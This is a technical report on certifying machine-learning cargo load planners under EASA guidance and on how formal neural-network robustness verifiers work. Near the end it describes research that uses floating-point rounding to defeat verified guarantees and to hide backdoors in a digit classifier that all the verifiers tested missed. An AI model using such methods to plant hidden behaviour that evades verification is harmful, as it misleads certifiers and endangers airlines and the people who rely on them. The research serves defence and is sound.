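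The fullest settled guidance is in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It sets numbered objectives and, for many of them, gives "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods EASA expects to accept. The paper is not law, but EASA has applied its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. Issue 02 covers tools that support or replace the work of airline operations staff, so it is relevant to a load planner used in an office as well as to equipment on board.

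### An ODD for a freighter load planner

The applicant first defines the conditions of use. EASA separates the operational domain, which describes where the whole system will work, from the operational design domain (ODD), which describes in more detail what the learned component must handle. The example ODD below, for a load planner on the MD-11 freighter, uses illustrative figures. An airline would take its own from the aircraft's manuals and its cargo records.

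| Variable | Range | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | MD-11 freighter, all positions usable | Other types; any blocked position or broken latch |
| Route | One to three flight legs | Longer routes |
| ULDs on the main deck | 10 to 26 | Cargo that spans two positions |
| ULDs on the lower deck | 0 to 32 | Loose cargo |
| Weight of each main-deck ULD | 0.3 to 6.8 tonnes | Booked or estimated weights |
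| Weight of each lower-deck ULD | 0.1 to 1.6 tonnes | Booked or estimated weights |
| Off-centre load within a ULD | Up to 10 percent of its length | Anything more uneven |
| Total payload | 20 to 93 tonnes | Nearly empty flights |
| Fuel at take-off | 30 to 110 tonnes | Fuel plans that change after loading starts |
| Special cargo | Up to four ULDs of dangerous goods from listed classes | Radioactive material, live animals |

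EASA expects the applicant to record how the range of one variable depends on the value of another, because a load can be too heavy even when each variable is within its own range. If every ULD had its maximum weight, for example, the cargo would weigh about 228 tonnes, roughly two and a half times the permitted payload.

The ODD can be narrower than the operational domain. For example, this airline may carry live animals but leave those flights to its human planners. The software then has to recognise any flight outside the ODD and hand it to them. EASA wants the requirements to include this monitoring from the start.

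A flight can also meet every operational condition and still be unlike the flights in the network's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) warns that the limits engineers set for a system do not always match the data limits relevant to the model. In the week before Christmas, for example, a flight's aircraft, route and weights might all be within range, but its mix of many light pallets and a few very heavy ones might hardly ever have occurred in training.

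### Data

Next the applicant writes requirements for the data (objective DA-04), covering its accuracy, its origin, its protection against corruption and the quality of its labels (the correct answers used in supervised learning). The booking records that Rizzo and colleagues studied would probably fail the accuracy requirement because they contain placeholder volumes.

Labelling is harder for load planning because someone has to decide what a correct plan is. If the labels are past plans by human experts, the network will learn the experts' habits, such as the forward balance in the plans that Vancroonenburg and colleagues studied. An airline could use a solver's plans instead. The network would then resemble what EASA calls a surrogate model, a fast substitute for a slower, more exact model. For surrogates, EASA also asks how accurate the original model is and how much uncertainty the substitute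 adds, but it may accept test data that come entirely from the original model.

The applicant then divides the data into three sets. The training set adjusts the parameters, the validation set helps engineers choose between versions, and the test set measures the final result. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. Cargo data could meet this rule and still produce a misleading test score. If the same customer ships the same machine parts every Tuesday, a random split puts near-copies in all three sets, and the network scores well on flights that closely resemble its training data. A test set from later months would be a fairer check.

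The data must also be complete, covering every part of the ODD, and representative, with cases in the right proportions. EASA drew here on Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), an EU-funded research project. The concept paper reports the project's finding that engineers must assess completeness case by case with several methods, which usually takes extensive expert work. One of the project's methods projects the data onto two or three dimensions so an expert can look for empty areas. Another compares samples from the training and test sets, and a third identifies regions so complex that they probably need more data. These methods help an expert find weaknesses but do not set a threshold for acceptable data.

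EASA says MLEAP also studied generalisation and robustness, but in Issue 02 EASA still left the details of the evidence on both to the project's later reports.

Stefani and colleagues propose numbers for representativeness, since EASA sets none. For each variable, they divide the range into bins and compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of cases expected in bin x and Q(x) is the share in the data. D is zero when the two match. The researchers rejected the chi-squared test, which EASA names as an option, as unsuitable for very large data sets. The test statistic grows with the number of samples, so even a trivial mismatch eventually fails. They call a divergence below 0.05 excellent, and one between 0.05 and 0.15 good and generally acceptable if the applicant gives a reason.

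Those thresholds can miss a serious gap. Suppose 10 percent of an airline's flights carry dangerous goods, but only 2 percent of the test flights do. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.98) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.02), or about 0.08, which counts as good. Yet the test set has only a fifth of the dangerous-goods flights it should have. The method also compares one variable at a time, so it would not detect if heavy loads and low fuel occurred together less often in the data than in service.

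### Training and generalisation bounds

Before training starts, the applicant describes the type of network, the training method and the performance it expects. It also has to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" (objective LM-04). Such a bound limits the gap between the errors seen during development and the errors to expect in service. A classical formula from statistical learning theory, which EASA gives as an example, is

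gap < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N].

N is the number of training examples, d measures how complicated a pattern this type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For a network with d = 100,000, a million training examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a gap of up to 0.55. Under this bound, a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong on more than half of all flights. To bring the gap below one percentage point, the airline would need about 12 billion examples.

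EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless an unreasonable amount of data is available. It points instead to bounds from testing, which do not depend on the network's size. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent test flights are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. An airline with 20 freighter flights a day would collect them in about two years.

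This is feasible, but one percentage point is very coarse compared with the failure rates in aviation's safety objectives. The bound also holds only if the test flights resemble those in service, so it depends on the work on data. The applicant must later confirm the promised bound on the test set (objective LM-14).

### Checking the trained model

EASA's main objectives for a planner differ in how much testing and how much proof they call for.

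| Objective | What the applicant should show | Method EASA expects |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10: requirements | The trained model meets its requirements | Tests based on the requirements, with an analysis that they cover every one |
| LM-11: stability of learning | Small changes in the data or the starting values do not upset training | Analysis of the training process |
| LM-12: stability of the model | Expected fluctuations in the input do not upset the output anywhere in the ODD | Verification cases for normal, edge and corner conditions |
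| LM-13: robustness | The model copes with adverse conditions | Tests with edge cases, inputs from outside the ODD and deliberately hostile inputs; formal methods are "promising" |
| IMP-06: preserved properties | Conversion to working software has not damaged the model | Specific methods, for example formal ones, are probably necessary |
| IMP-11: requirements after integration | The deployed model meets its requirements within the larger component | Tests based on the requirements |

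EASA accepts testing for most objectives and does not require formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour) for the trained model. This matters because an airline can test a large planner but may be unable to prove much about it.

Requirements-based verification is the most familiar of these objectives. A load planner's requirements would include a centre of gravity inside the envelope at every stage of the flight, no position over its weight limit and enough distance between incompatible goods. The ODD has to accompany them. The fast version of AI2STOW failed on longer voyages, so a requirement that didn't state the route length would leave out the condition on which the result depended.

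For stability, the applicant first has to decide what may change when an input changes slightly. A requirement that the proposed plan stay inside the envelope for every weight within the accuracy of the scale is better than one that the plan stay the same, which would reject good planners. If a pallet weighs 3,010 kilograms instead of 3,000, for example, a good planner may swap it with a neighbour of almost the same weight, and both plans are safe.

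Researchers who write proofs about networks usually call this kind of property robustness, but EASA calls it stability and uses "robustness" for adverse conditions. The concept paper places formal methods under robustness, although a proof that small input changes are harmless most directly supports the stability objective. EASA also notes that formal methods seem limited to "local evaluations", which are checks around chosen inputs. The stability objective covers the whole ODD, so an applicant with many local proofs still has to account for the inputs between them.

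EASA also describes using an optimisation program to search for an input that makes the network fail. Engineers can add any input it finds to the training data and retrain the network.

### From the trained model to the deployed one

Before putting a trained network into service, engineers usually freeze its parameters, remove the parts needed only for training and convert it to another file format. They often also simplify its arithmetic, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits. Such simplifications can change the output, so EASA wants engineers to assess them before they finish checking the trained model. Later steps must leave the network's behaviour unchanged within a stated tolerance.

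The tolerance for a load planner has to be set carefully because the planner's output is a choice of positions. The network may score two positions at 0.5001 and 0.4999, and a tiny rounding error can then move a five-tonne pallet from one to the other. The scores would barely differ, so engineers also have to compare the finished plans and their balance.

After converting the model, the applicant reruns the test set, repeats the stability and robustness checks, and tests the model with the software around it. Ordinary software guidelines apply to the code that performs the network's arithmetic. Comparing platforms is much simpler if a load planner runs on the same office computers during verification and in service, but it may be a major task on an aircraft. EASA notes that existing guidance does not cover graphics processors, which many networks need for speed.

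Finally, the applicant reviews the verification itself by reassessing the ODD, checking that the test data cover it, and confirming that no planned check is missing.

### How much of the ODD the tests must cover

In this final review, EASA looks for performance results on all pairs of ODD variables and for stability across the whole ODD (objective LM-16). If each of the ten variables in the table above has ten bins, the 45 pairs of variables give 4,500 combinations of two bins, while the whole ODD has ten billion combinations. The actual number is higher still, because each of up to 58 ULDs has its own weight.

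Testing conditions in pairs is manageable, but it can miss a danger that arises only when three occur together. Heavy pallets may be safe with a low fuel load, and dangerous goods may be too. A flight with all three may leave only a far-aft position for the last heavy pallet.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to shrink the full set of combinations. Engineers first merge variables that describe similar conditions. They then work out which variables depend on each other, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide what remains into bins, with finer bins where the risk is greater. Coverage is the share of remaining combinations that contain at least one test case, and it must reach 100 percent. If it doesn't, the method lists the untested combinations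 so that engineers can create tests for them.

The researchers tested this method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables have about 55 million combinations at full resolution, but the researchers used a coarser grid. The method removed roughly 60 percent of the space to be checked without discarding any combination that mattered for safety. Much of this reduction came from simple physics. For example, two aircraft approaching each other vertically at 6,400 feet per minute cover only about 530 feet in five seconds, so they cannot collide in that time if they start 1,500 feet apart.

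It is less clear how well this would work for cargo. A load plan has dozens of weights, and no law links the weight of one customer's pallet to another's, whereas collision avoidance has few variables and exact laws of motion. Engineers could replace the separate weights with summary figures, such as the total and the heaviest, but two loads with the same figures can need very different plans. The method also excludes categories with no natural order, so it would exclude classes of dangerous goods. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that one good result in each bin does not prove that the rest of the bin is safe.

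### Reinforcement learning and advanced automation

Issue 02 does not cover reinforcement learning, and the first half of the W is a poor fit for it. A supervised model learns from a fixed set of data that engineers can inspect, whereas a reinforcement-learning policy generates data in a simulator as it trains, and each decision affects which situations it meets next. The evidence therefore has to cover the simulator, the reward and any records used to build them.

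EASA intends Proposed Issue 03 to complete the technical scope of its AI guidance. It adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the proposal's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. Either a person steps in remotely when the system raises an alert, or a separate system takes over the monitoring.

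According to the summary, EASA could also lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system clearly makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Companies could also collect evidence in "shadow operations". For example, a neural-network load planner might propose a plan for every flight for a year while staff continued to load by their own plans.

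*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024), from Delft University of Technology, presents a more concrete scheme for reinforcement learning. The scheme sorts applications into four levels by how much harm they could do and how much authority they have. Level A is the strictest, and each level includes the requirements of those below it.

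| Level | The training simulator | The policy's actions | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Applicant declares it a fair representation of real operations | No forbidden actions in the most common situations | Applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C | Proven to be reasonably similar | No forbidden actions in single decisions or sequences, for expected uses | Extensive robustness tests |
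| B | Proven similar, with the main uncertainties tested | As for C, and no temporary move into a bad state | New certification |
| A | Real operations in safe conditions, or a highly faithful simulator | As for B, with safeguards against undesirable actions | New certification after any change |

The rule on temporary bad states is useful for cargo. A policy that assigns pallets one by one may fill the rear first and correct the balance later. This does no harm during planning, but if the ramp crew loads in the same order, the aircraft can tip onto its tail.

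Other parts of the scheme would be very hard to meet. At Levels A and B, a policy that relies on a neural network may take an action in a given state only if the applicant has already tested that combination. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to arrange 26 different pallets in 26 positions, so a load planner could comply only if the authority let a group of similar plans count as one combination. For the lower levels, the scheme does not define a "good degree of similarity". Ribeiro and colleagues present the scheme as a starting point and have not yet tried it on applications close to real use.

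### The industry standard

Manufacturers would prefer one detailed standard that both EASA and the FAA accept. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked on one since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They say the first issue will cover only models that learn offline from labelled data and then stay fixed. It will apply up to DAL C, so applicants cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for a higher level. It will also leave out cybersecurity and human factors.

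For air traffic software, the draft standard goes one level higher than EASA's concept paper, so an air traffic provider could meet the standard and still exceed what EASA initially accepts. The draft covers only aircraft and air traffic systems, so it excludes an airline's office load planner, although the airline could use the draft's methods.

The standard, ED-324, is late. Its first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but at the start of December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The supporting information, worked examples and a study of what reinforcement learning would require are planned for June 2027, so the first applicants may have the standard for months before they have examples of its use.

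### Retraining, suppliers and responsibility

Airlines change aircraft, routes and customers, so a load planner will need occasional retraining. EASA accepts only models that stay frozen in service, so each retrained version is a new model that needs its own evidence. The concept paper lists which objectives apply again after four kinds of change: a new setting such as another airport, a new function, new development tools and new computing hardware. New hardware mostly affects the implementation steps, but a new setting requires revisiting most of the work on data, training and verification. The list does not cover retraining the same network for the same job on newer data, which is the change an airline would make most often.

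The need for an independent test set makes frequent retraining difficult. If engineers test several versions of a model and keep the one with the best score, the test set is no longer independent, because they used it to choose the model. EASA warns that they may then need a new test set. An airline that retrained every month could not collect 15,000 new flights each time.

One solution would be for the authority to approve a fixed ODD, fixed requirements and an automated series of tests in advance. The airline could then release any retrained version that passed, but changes outside those limits would need new approval. EASA already encourages automated testing, strict version control and checks for changes in the data, but it does not promise that a company may release new versions on that basis. Under the Delft scheme, advance approval might work at Levels C and D, but not at A or B.

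Airlines will probably buy load planners rather than build them. For a bought model, EASA lets the buyer rely on the supplier's documents for much of the training evidence, including the generalisation bounds and the stability of learning. If the documents fall short, the buyer has to meet those objectives itself, which is hardly possible without the training data. The buyer must also prepare its own test data, check that the supplier's ODD fits its operation and switch off functions it does not use.

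A supplier may refuse to hand over its training data because the data contain other airlines' bookings. It could still share the operational design domain (ODD), summaries of how the data are distributed across it, training records, test results and a list of known faults. An authority could inspect the data so that the airline buying the planner doesn't have to see them. The airline would then run its own flights through the planner, since one that works well for a carrier of electronics may not work as well for a carrier that mostly flies flowers.

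The contract must also specify who may change the model. If a supplier installs a new version overnight, the airline's evidence may no longer cover the planner it is using. EASA asks for version control of the model, the data sets and the tools that process them, so the airline should be able to tell which version produced each plan. At Levels 1 and 2, EASA regards the person who uses the system as still accountable for the operation. This is fair to a load supervisor only if they have the time, information and authority to reject a plan.

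## How a formal robustness check works

EASA's stability objective requires that expected fluctuations in the input do not disrupt a model's output. Tests can only sample those fluctuations, because even two slightly inaccurate pallet weights could have too many combinations of values to try. A formal robustness check covers every combination at once. A program called a verifier works through the network's arithmetic and tries to prove that no permitted change to the input leads to an unacceptable output.

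### What the verifier has to prove

Engineers give the verifier a trained network f, a perturbation set S and a safe set. S contains every changed version x′ of an input x that the check should cover, and the safe set contains the acceptable outputs. The robustness property is then

for every x′ in S, f(x′) is in the safe set.

Suppose a small network estimates the imbalance between an aircraft's forward and aft holds. The declared load is 10 tonnes in each hold, and either figure may be wrong by 10 percent, so S contains every pair of loads a and b between 9 and 11 tonnes. The network computes

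y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function that replaces every negative value with zero. The limit on y is 2.5 tonnes.

In this network, y is the difference between the two loads, so a person can see that the worst case is 11 − 9 = 2 tonnes. A network with thousands of ReLUs is too complex to solve by inspection, so a verifier has to find the worst case mechanically.

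Many networks choose between options instead of computing a quantity. A planner that picks a position for a pallet might score every position and take the highest. To prove that the choice stays the same throughout S, the verifier has to show that the chosen position's score minus each other position's score is always positive. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, treats this as a separate minimisation for each alternative, which finds the smallest difference over S and checks that it is above zero.

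All of this concerns local robustness, meaning robustness around one input. A proof for two loads of 10 tonnes does not cover loads of 14 and 12. Global robustness means that any two inputs in the domain that are close together give outputs that are close together. The two-hold network has this property, since changing each load by up to 0.1 tonnes never changes y by more than 0.2. A network that accepts some loads and rejects others cannot be globally robust, because two almost identical loads on either side of the boundary between "accept" and "reject" get different answers.

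Robustness also differs from a requirement such as "never exceed 2.5 tonnes". With loads of 15 and 10 tonnes, the two-hold network still outputs about 5 tonnes when the loads change slightly, so its output is stable but twice the limit. A planner that swaps two pallets of almost equal weight has an unstable output but breaks no limit. A verifier can check either kind of requirement, because engineers choose the safe set. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that the two can also coincide. If S surrounds a state in which one action is dangerous, proving that the policy never picks that action in S establishes both safety and robustness.

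### Why exact checking is hard

A ReLU is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. As long as no ReLU changes state, the network is a linear formula, and finding the largest value of a linear formula over a box of inputs is easy. But each ReLU that can change state within S may double the number of on-off patterns, the same growth that makes coverage testing impractical. The two-hold network has at most four patterns. A smaller S makes the problem easier because fewer ReLUs can change state within it.

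Exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem in every case. Edoardo Manino's benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, helps explain why. It turns logic puzzles made of clauses such as "p or q or not r" into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output only if its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve all these puzzles quickly, and solving them is a standard NP-complete problem.

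To deal with this, verifiers either calculate bounds that need little computation but may be too loose, or divide the problem into cases, and the best tools combine both methods.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method takes in the lowest and highest value of each input and returns the lowest and highest value that each output could have. It works forward one layer at a time. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. For the two holds, the steps are:

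- a − b lies between 9 − 11 = −2 and 11 − 9 = 2, and so does b − a.
- Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 2.
- Their sum y lies between 0 and 4.

Since 4 is above the limit of 2.5, the method cannot prove the property, but it has not found a violation either. For y to reach 4, a would have to exceed b by two tonnes while b exceeded a by two tonnes, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic misses this because it treats the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on the same loads. In a deep network, this kind of error tends to build up from layer to layer.

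A verifier based on interval bounds is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. It is not complete, so even with unlimited time it may neither prove a property nor find a counterexample.

### Linear relaxation

CROWN and the methods that grew out of it bound each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. If the input z of a ReLU can vary between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

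αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1, and

y ≤ [(a − b)/2 + 1] + [(b − a)/2 + 1] = 2.

The loads cancel and the bound falls from 4 to 2, which proves the property. In a larger network, the method substitutes such lines back through the layers until it has two linear functions of the inputs, one below the output and one above it. A simple formula then gives their highest and lowest values over S. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts each α to make the bounds as tight as possible.

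The bound is not always this good. Suppose the engineers change the network so that it adds any excess of the forward load over the aft load to any total above 20 tonnes:

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(a + b − 20).

Both ReLU inputs still range from −2 to 2. The upper lines now add up to a − 8, which can be as high as 3, although the true maximum is 2. Linear relaxation alone therefore cannot prove that a limit of 2.5 holds.

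### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. In the original example, it splits on the sign of a − b. If a is at least as large as b, the second ReLU is off and y = a − b, which is at most 2. If b is larger, the first ReLU is off and y = b − a, which is also at most 2. Both bounds are below 2.5, so interval bounds on the two cases are enough to prove the property.

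The modified network needs one more split. When a is at most b, the first ReLU is off and the relaxed bound on the second is 2, so that case is done. When a is larger, the bound is still 3, and the verifier splits again on whether the total exceeds 20 tonnes. If it does, y = 2a − 20, and if not, y = a − b. Neither can exceed 2, so the verifier has proved the property with three cases instead of all four patterns. Splitting this way can save far more work on a large network, but in the worst case the number of cases still doubles with every ReLU.

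A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of each load in half gives four smaller squares, and interval bounds give at most 2 tonnes in each. This works well for networks with few inputs, but for a freighter with 58 ULDs, halving the range of each ULD's weight would produce 2⁵⁸ boxes, or about 3 × 10¹⁷.

Splitting on ReLUs is complete, because once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, only linear problems remain. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, bounds many cases in parallel on a graphics processor and uses the condition that defines each case, such as a ≥ b, to tighten that case's bounds. Verifiers usually also search for a counterexample by changing the input step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. This search can quickly show that a property is false, but finding no counterexample doesn't prove the property true.

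### Mixed-integer and SMT solvers

The mixed-integer programs that plan cargo can also check networks. For each ReLU that may change state, engineers add a variable d that is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. In the two-hold example, the output r of the first ReLU has to satisfy

r ≥ 0, r ≥ a − b, r ≤ 2d, r ≤ a − b + 2(1 − d).

If d is 0, these inequalities force r to be 0, and if d is 1, they force r to equal a − b. The solver maximises y subject to all such inequalities for the network. It returns the exact maximum, 2 tonnes, and a pair of loads that produces it. Everett warns that solving is often too slow to be practical for networks of a reasonable size, so tools such as α,β-CROWN use this method only for smaller ones.

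Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. Given a description of a violation, here loads between 9 and 11 tonnes for which y exceeds 2.5, a solver returns "SAT" with a counterexample if such loads exist and "UNSAT" if they do not, so an applicant hopes for "UNSAT". Reluplex, published in 2017, first solves the linear part of the problem without the ReLUs, then tries to repair any ReLU whose output does not match its input. It splits the problem into cases only when repairs fail.

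*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to a solver for logic puzzles. When a combination of on-off states turns out to be impossible, the tool identifies which states caused the conflict and skips every later combination that contains them.

### Randomised smoothing and other statistical methods

Randomised smoothing scales to much larger networks but gives up certainty. It takes in a classifier, an amount of random noise and a number of samples. Suppose a network accepts or rejects a pair of hold loads. The method adds normally distributed noise to the loads many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the majority answer. If the network accepts with probability p, where p is above one half, the majority answer stays the same for any change in the loads of length less than

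R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 tonnes and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16 tonnes. That does not cover the example, because an error of one tonne in each load is a change of length √2, or about 1.41 tonnes.

The formula is exact, but the method estimates p from samples, so it returns a radius that is correct with, say, 99.9 percent confidence, or no answer if the vote is too close. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so an airline would have to use the vote in service, with all its extra runs. Marzari and colleagues say that early probabilistic methods of this kind make restrictive assumptions about noise or focus on classification. Smoothing would therefore suit a network that accepts or rejects loads better than one that produces a full load plan.

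Other statistical methods estimate how often a random change within S causes a failure. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems with one such method, RoMA, which fits a normal distribution to the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 percent of an exact count and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact count. However, Levy and Perl acknowledge that the confidence scores do not always follow a normal distribution. A poor fit makes the estimates least reliable in the tail of the distribution, where the rare failures that matter to aviation lie.

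### What "unknown" means

A verifier can report that the property holds, give a counterexample showing that it fails, or return "unknown". "Unknown" means only that the verifier reached no conclusion, so the network may be safe or have a serious fault. An incomplete method may return "unknown" because its bounds were too loose, as the interval bounds were for the two cargo holds, and a complete method may do so because it ran out of time or memory.

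Engineers can respond by allowing more time, using a tighter method or retraining the network to be easier to verify. They can also shrink S until the proof succeeds, but the proof then covers smaller errors than they intended. A proof that covers 1 percent errors in declared weight is of little use to an airline that needs protection against 10 percent errors.

Unknown results are common even for networks trained to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled 83.5 percent of its test images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0 percent of all test images kept their correct label under small changes, and it ran out of time on 6.6 percent after 1,000 seconds per image. An applicant would have to count the images that timed out as unproved.

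### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best public measure of progress is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same set of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams competed on 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total.

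α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. It solved 3,164 of the main problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on seven benchmarks, ordered by network size.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | Transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
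| Remaining life of aircraft parts | Convolutional | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Power-grid planning | ReLU layers plus a constraint calculation | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| Traffic signs | Binarised (most parameters are +1 or −1) | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| CIFAR-100 images | Residual (with shortcuts between layers) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
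| ImageNet photographs | Convolutional (VGG-16) | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

Levy and Perl put the practical limit of exact methods at a few thousand neurons, but these results exceed it. A network's size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem on a network with 138 million parameters, but only 62 percent of those on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers multiply varying quantities by each other, and straight lines bound a product less tightly than they bound a ReLU. The problems also differed in that some of those on the large network changed only a single pixel, and the time limit for that network averaged 20 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the transformers.

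These percentages do not measure how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary questions, because several benchmarks exclude easy questions. The vision transformer benchmark excludes every image that a basic linear relaxation could verify and every image for which a quick attack found a counterexample.

The competition results also show how much splitting into cases helps. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's total.

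The power-grid benchmark is the most relevant one for a learned load planner. Its networks predict how much each generator should produce, which is the solution to an optimisation problem. Further layers calculate how far the prediction breaks the grid's limits, and the verifier bounds the worst violation when demand varies around a known case. Engineers could attach a centre-of-gravity calculation to a load planner in the same way. The results depended heavily on the tool, with the four best entries overall solving 68, 66, 48 and 40 of the 69 problems. Load planning would be harder in one respect, because a ULD has to go into one position or another, whereas a generator's output can change gradually.

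Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard for writing properties, released in 2026, lets engineers refer to several networks in one property. They can then compare two runs of the same network, as global robustness requires, or a network with its retrained successor. The organisers want to move the competition fully to this version next year.

### The verified network and the deployed one

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. A computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order and precision of its calculations affect the answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the 1 disappears in rounding, and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

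Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can make a neural network fail on inputs for which it was proved robust. They worked with image classifiers and MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could only just prove that the classification was robust, then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to an error. From there, they made random changes of less than a millionth to the pixels until rounding made the network misclassify the image. Different implementations of the same network, on ordinary processors and graphics processors, had different rounding errors, so they searched for counterexamples to each one separately. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations even around unaltered test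 images.

How much this matters depends on the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a method that uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the best score and its rival can shrink as the input changes. If the gap at x is larger than L × ε, no change of size ε can alter the answer. Murray tested three normally trained image classifiers, searching around the certified test images for a permitted change that would alter the answer in 32-bit arithmetic, and found none. Counterexamples existed only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice.

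Murray then added a very large number inside each network and subtracted its effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this changed almost nothing, but on a computer it greatly increased the rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was still 98.3 percent accurate. The method still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For one of the other networks, at least 7.9 percent of the certificates were false.

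Szász and colleagues used rounding to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. They added small detectors that respond to the precision or order of the calculation. One network's accuracy fell from 98.1 percent in 64-bit arithmetic to 0.1 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another's changed just as sharply when it processed ten images at a time instead of one, on the same graphics processor and with the same software. All ten verifier set-ups the researchers tested missed both the backdoor that depended on precision and the best-hidden backdoor that depended on the order of addition, although the latter did not activate on any of the systems tested.

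Rounding is therefore a small problem for an airline that trains its own load planner. In the two-hold example, the proved maximum is half a tonne below the limit, while rounding a load of 11 tonnes to 32 bits changes it by less than a gram. Engineers can guard against ordinary rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. An airline that buys a planner has more reason to worry, because the supplier, or someone who tampered with the supplier's files, could hide behaviour that appears only on the airline's computers.

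Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough if the deployed computer may add the same numbers in a different order. They expect a practical solution to need strong assumptions about the computer, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. Such assumptions are more realistic for a dedicated computer on an aircraft than for a shared office server. Murray instead calculates the largest possible rounding error over the whole perturbation set and requires a correspondingly larger gap between the scores. The check takes milliseconds per input, but so far it handles only fairly simple, fully connected networks.

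### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

Verifiers are complex programs and contain bugs. In the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 such answers, which its developer attributed to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These figures include invalid or missing counterexamples, which waste engineers' time but, unlike false proofs, do not make an unsafe network look safe.

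The competition cannot catch every false proof, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. They accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Since 2026, a counterexample has counted against another tool's proof only if it breaks the property exactly in a reference run, so that rounding alone cannot overturn a correct result.

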